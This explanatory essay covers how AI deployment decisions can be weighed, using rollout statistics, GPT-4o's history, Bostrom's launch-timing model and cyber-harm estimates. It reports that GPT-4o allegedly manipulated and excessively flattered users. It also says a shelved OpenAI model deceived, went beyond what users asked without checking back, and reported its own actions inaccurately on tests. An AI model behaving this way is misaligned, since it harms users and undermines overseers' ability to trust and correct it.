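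The laws also treat death or serious injury to 50 people as equal to $1 billion in property damage. This values each casualty at $20 million, about one and a half times the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation uses for a death. Because the laws count a serious injury the same as a death, an incident that seriously injures 51 people passes the limit, but one that kills 49 does not unless it also destroys enough property.

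The single-incident condition matters most for chatbots. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides in a year, each in a different home, no single incident would come close to 50 deaths. A measure of excess deaths would in principle include those suicides, but the statutory definition would not. The hypothetical deployment with 30 deaths among ten million users would not meet that definition either, even if all 30 had happened in one week.

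### GPT-4o, from launch to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT 21 months later. In between, it changed the model, withdrew it and brought it back.

At launch, only people in OpenAI's own tests had used the model, so the company had no outcomes to measure. The plaintiffs in the November 2025 lawsuits allege that OpenAI released it too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and flattered users excessively. A four-week trial like the one Fang and colleagues later ran, with a question about life satisfaction added, could have tested part of that claim before launch. It would have measured the average effect on users, but with 981 people it would probably have missed the rare users whom flattery drew into delusions.

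In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and then withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering. The company later said that the few users who tried it early had seemed to like it, while some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users' preferences were available in time for the decision but favored the wrong one. Asking the same users a few weeks later how their lives were going might have given a different result, though probably not with so few users.

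OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for subscribers within days after some paying users protested. According to OpenAI (2026), these users said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The protest was a rough measure of willingness to accept, since these users wanted a lot in return for giving the model up. It did not capture users who were better off without the model, because they had little reason to write in. A list of deaths would also have been of little use at the time, because the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death came later that month and most of the other lawsuits followed in November.

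OpenAI could have better measured how losing GPT-4o affected people by first removing it from a random half of its regular users and surveying both halves a month later. If losing the model lowered life satisfaction by half a point, about 250 people in each group would have been enough to detect it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It said this was because newer models now had more personality and better support for creative work, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits or any harm to users in the announcement.

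The 0.1% figure is a weak reason on its own for retiring GPT-4o. Only subscribers could choose the model, so the figure understates how many people would have wanted it. If the percentage refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, it comes to about 800,000 people, probably those most attached to GPT-4o. If losing it lowered their life satisfaction by half a point for three months, the loss would be 100,000 WELLBYs. But retiring it would have been a gain if it had been keeping them from their friends.

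Excess deaths would have been more informative for this group than for all ChatGPT users. Among 800,000 people, about 72 would die by suicide in a year at the world rate and 120 at the American rate. If GPT-4o had doubled the risk, the increase would have been much larger than the chance variation of about ten deaths. But people who stay with a discontinued chatbot may be lonelier than average, so OpenAI would also have needed to compare them with similar people who used other models.

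OpenAI had a stronger argument for retiring GPT-4o than the one it gave. It estimated that later safeguards and model updates had greatly reduced the rate of bad replies to people in crisis, and it believed that the newer models offered most of what users liked about GPT-4o. If both were true, GPT-4o would probably fail the risk-utility test, and nobody would need to calculate a total.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

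OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting accurately what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

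Both tests are stand-in measures, and nobody has published how often a model that oversteps its instructions harms anyone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, likens releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and notes that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm. This weakens the comparison, because engineers know roughly how many crashes a given brake failure will cause.

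OpenAI also could not have calculated what users lost when it shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so users waited perhaps a month for an improved model. If GPT-6.1 would have raised the life satisfaction of a billion people by 0.001 points for that month, they lost about 83,000 WELLBYs, but no trial could detect such a gain. A fixed bar lets a company decide without either number, but outsiders must trust the company to set and apply it. Another of the experts, Fazl Barez, welcomed the decision but argued that it should not depend on a company's voluntary process.

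A model can also reach one of the framework's limits without misbehaving. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks, one level above High. That judgment was about what a model could do in the wrong hands, whereas the reasons OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra were about what the model did when given ordinary tasks.

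### Launching, widening, changing and withdrawing

For each kind of decision, the best measure is usually the one closest to people's lives that can give a result before the decision is due. The sample sizes below again assume that life-satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 and that the study has an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Decision | Comparison | Measure available in time | Sample needed |
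|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Having the product or not | Tests of the model, then a short trial that asks about life satisfaction | About 1,600 people in each group to detect 0.2 points |
| Widen | Early users and people still waiting | Life satisfaction and a count of serious cases | 100,000 people in each group to detect 0.025 points |
| Change | New version and old version | Stand-in measures with a known link to outcomes | About 3,200 crisis conversations on each version to detect a fall in bad replies from 10% to 8% |
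| Withdraw | Losing the product and keeping it | Life satisfaction of current users | About 250 people in each group to detect a drop of 0.5 points |

A trial before launch can show whether a product does ordinary users noticeable good or harm within a few weeks, but not whether it is safe. If none of 1,600 users has a serious crisis, the true risk could still be as high as one in 530, because by a standard rule of thumb the upper limit is about three divided by the number of users. For a product that treats an illness, such as a therapy app, a health questionnaire should replace or accompany the life-satisfaction question, since a health service will want to compare the product with other treatments in QALYs.

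When a company widens access, it can for the first time study enough people to look for rare harms. People randomly assigned to wait for access provide a baseline, but measuring users' life satisfaction will still miss slow effects, such as loss of skill, and harm to people who don't use the product.

Stand-in measures are the only practical choice here, because changes come too often for outcome trials and each one affects people's lives too little. These measures can be quick. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users have a crisis conversation in a given week, so a million people on each version would produce about 1,500 such conversations a week, and the comparison in the table would take a little over two weeks. The developer would still have to follow up some of those users occasionally to check that better replies prevent harm.

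Before withdrawing a product, a company needs to know what its users will turn to instead, because some may move to a rival with weaker safeguards. A survey of current users leaves out anyone who died or quit, so evidence of serious harm should count even if most current users would be unhappy to lose the product. If a safer version is available, a handful of deaths that the product probably caused can justify withdrawal, even though they are far too few to estimate a rate.

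### A stopping limit for a staged rollout

A company that releases a system in stages must decide at each stage whether to widen access, and each additional check of the data raises the chance of a false alarm. If it checks the accumulating data ten times at the ordinary 5% standard, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A company that stops whenever the numbers look bad will therefore stop too often, while one that has learned to expect false alarms may ignore a real problem.

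The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a solution in the 1940s, and researchers have since used related methods to monitor new vaccines. The company first chooses an increase in risk that it will not accept, *R*. If *R* is 2, it will not accept a doubling. After each check, it calculates

$$L = x \ln R - (R - 1)E$$

where *x* is the number of serious cases among the early users and *E* is the number expected among them if the product had no effect. The rollout stops if *L* rises to 2.77 and moves to the next stage if *L* falls to −1.56. In between, the company keeps the rollout at its current size and goes on counting. These limits keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5% and the chance of missing a real doubling at about 20%, however often anyone looks.

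| Cases expected with no effect | Stop at | Widen at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 or more | 0 |
| 5 | 12 or more | 4 or fewer |
| 10 | 19 or more | 12 or fewer |
| 20 | 33 or more | 26 or fewer |

Suppose a company gives a new companion feature to 160,000 people. At the usual rate of 25 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, it should expect ten cases in three months. If the feature doubles the risk, there will be about 20, and the rollout will probably stop. If the company instead estimates the expected number from a waiting group of the same size, that group's count also varies by chance, so with ten cases in the waiting group the stopping limit rises from 19 to 24.

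The choice of *R* depends on the outcome measure. Suppose the feature gives each user 0.01 WELLBYs a year, or 1,000 WELLBYs per 100,000 users, and each case of psychosis takes away 20 WELLBYs. The total stays positive until the feature causes 50 extra cases per 100,000 people, tripling the usual rate, so someone who trusts the total would set *R* at 3. Someone who thinks that small gains for many users cannot make up for another person's psychosis would set it lower. A lower *R* requires more data, and more users are exposed while it is collected. Detecting a 50% increase, for example, takes about three and a half times as much data as detecting a doubling.

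This rule needs some additions. The company should publish the limits before the first stage so that it can't relax them later. It should pause after a single case if independent reviewers think that the product probably caused it and that a simple change would have prevented it. It should also require evidence of benefit, for example by widening access only if the uncertainty range for life satisfaction excludes a loss of more than 0.05 points. The company also needs follow-up calls or links to health records, because missed cases would make the count *x* too low and the rollout seem safer than it is.

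### A launch decision in QALYs

Some researchers have built formal models of the release decision that measure outcomes in a single unit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone will die of something without it.

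The simplest version compares launching at once with never launching. An average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies. With a probability of failure *x*, launching increases life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

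which is true for any risk below about 97%. To use QALYs, one multiplies each side by the quality of life in question. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to about 98.6%.

Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life were also twice as good.

The more useful question is how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In the basic model, if *r* is the current risk and it falls at a rate *s* each year, waiting is worthwhile as long as

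$$s\,r > m_0(1 - r) - m_1$$

where *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death now (1 in 40) and *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The left side is how much safer a year's wait makes the launch. The right side is roughly the chance of dying in that year and missing a launch that would have gone well.

If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year and about five years if it falls by 50% a year. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Bostrom's tables show the same pattern, with the longest delays when safety improves at an intermediate to slow rate.

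Other versions of the model discount future years, allow for people's dislike of risking their lives, and add safety tests whose results determine the launch date. Discounting and dislike of risk usually lengthen the wait. With tests, the best plan is usually to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system.

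The main objection is that Bostrom's model counts only people who already exist, a deliberate choice that leaves future generations for later work. If future generations counted, a launch that killed everyone would also prevent all the lives that might have followed, and much longer delays could be worthwhile. Averaging also hides conflicts between living people. Old and seriously ill people would do better with an early launch, while young and healthy people have less to lose by waiting, yet an early launch puts everyone's life at risk whether or not they agree. Bostrom accepts that the analysis does not by itself imply any policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

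### Open weights and a head start for defenders

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the decision companies now face about whether to let people download an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. The four options are to keep the model behind controlled access, give it to selected defenders first, release it for download with safeguards, or release it for download with almost no safeguards.

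Commey's starting point is that withholding a model only delays people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. Well-funded attackers may steal it, copy it or use a foreign equivalent, while a volunteer who maintains free software has fewer options. If each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, the extra capability that a release gives the group by time *t* is

$$\Delta C = q\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

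where *q* is how useful the model is to it. In the baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds 0.39 units to the attackers' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. Release can still do more harm overall, because it also helps petty criminals who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

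Welfare is the discounted value of the benefits minus the harms, less a one-off penalty for irreversible releases. In the baseline, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years, though safeguarded open release is nearly as good. Defenders have to use that time to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute. With the baseline figures, they have about a 72% chance of doing so, but a one-year head start is enough only 11% of the time when defenders are slow and attackers are fast.

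The result depends heavily on the inputs, which are illustrative. Across 2,048 combinations, safeguarded open release was best in 44%, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted release in 7%. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, controlled access rose to 32%. These percentages are shares of the chosen combinations, not probabilities that each policy is best. The loss from a catastrophe is also an input, so the model can show which release decision follows from a given estimate of that loss but cannot provide the estimate.

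Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, a game between an attacker and a defender in which the AI company chooses when each gets access. Giving both sides the AI system at once does not help the defender, who has to test a fix and wait for people to install it, while the attacker needs only one working exploit. They argue that safety frameworks cover whether to deploy a system but not the order in which people get it. Part of their evidence is weaker than it appears, because they estimated the two sides' capabilities by questioning a panel of language models.

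### Cyber attacks in dollars

Anterola and colleagues measure harm in dollars. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the average loss, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. They multiply the difference by an exposure factor that depends on the type of release. The factor is 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for downloadable weights.

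The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, public access would add about $68 billion of expected losses a year. To bring that down to $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. If cybercrime actually costs only $100 billion a year, public access would still add about $14 billion.

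The comparison with the statute is loose, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of phishing, email fraud and other common crimes, while the legal limit of $1 billion applies to a single incident. Thousands of small frauds can together exceed that limit without any of them being a catastrophe under the law. The researchers assumed the figures for exposure and for how much AI helps attackers, and they counted no benefit from AI that helps defenders. They show that removing all the common crimes would still leave about $18 billion from more skilled attackers, but a full answer would also need an estimate of how much AI helps stop those attackers.

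For biological weapons, the researchers measure casualties instead of dollars, and conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a limit on harm. They propose using the cyber calculation to help choose a capability test that triggers stronger safeguards, not to decide releases. The test in this case is whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all, and the company would still have to make its own assessment before deploying.

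### What an average over users leaves out

These models can account for unlikely catastrophes, which surveys and trials of users cannot. Suppose that a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000. But in 999 cases out of 1,000 the attack never happens, so trials, surveys and death registers will show no such harm, and in the remaining case the evidence will come too late.

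Adding the 1,000 expected deaths to a WELLBY total would not solve the problem. If experts' estimates of the probability ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the expected deaths would range from 100 to 10,000, or from 35,000 to 3.5 million WELLBYs at the invented deployment's 350 WELLBYs per death. Carefully measuring how users feel could make little difference to such a total, and a company that wanted to release the model would only need to choose an optimistic expert.

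This is a good reason to set a separate limit for catastrophes, based on tests of what the model can do, before anyone knows how popular the product will be. It is a weaker reason to ignore benefits altogether. If no benefit could ever change the limit, any reduction in risk, however small, would justify any delay, and none of the companies acts as if it believes that.

The victims of a cyber attack or a biological weapon may never have used the AI system involved, so even a perfect survey of its users would miss most of them. It would also miss some of the people who benefit. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. This made everyone who uses Firefox a little safer, including the majority who have never used the model.
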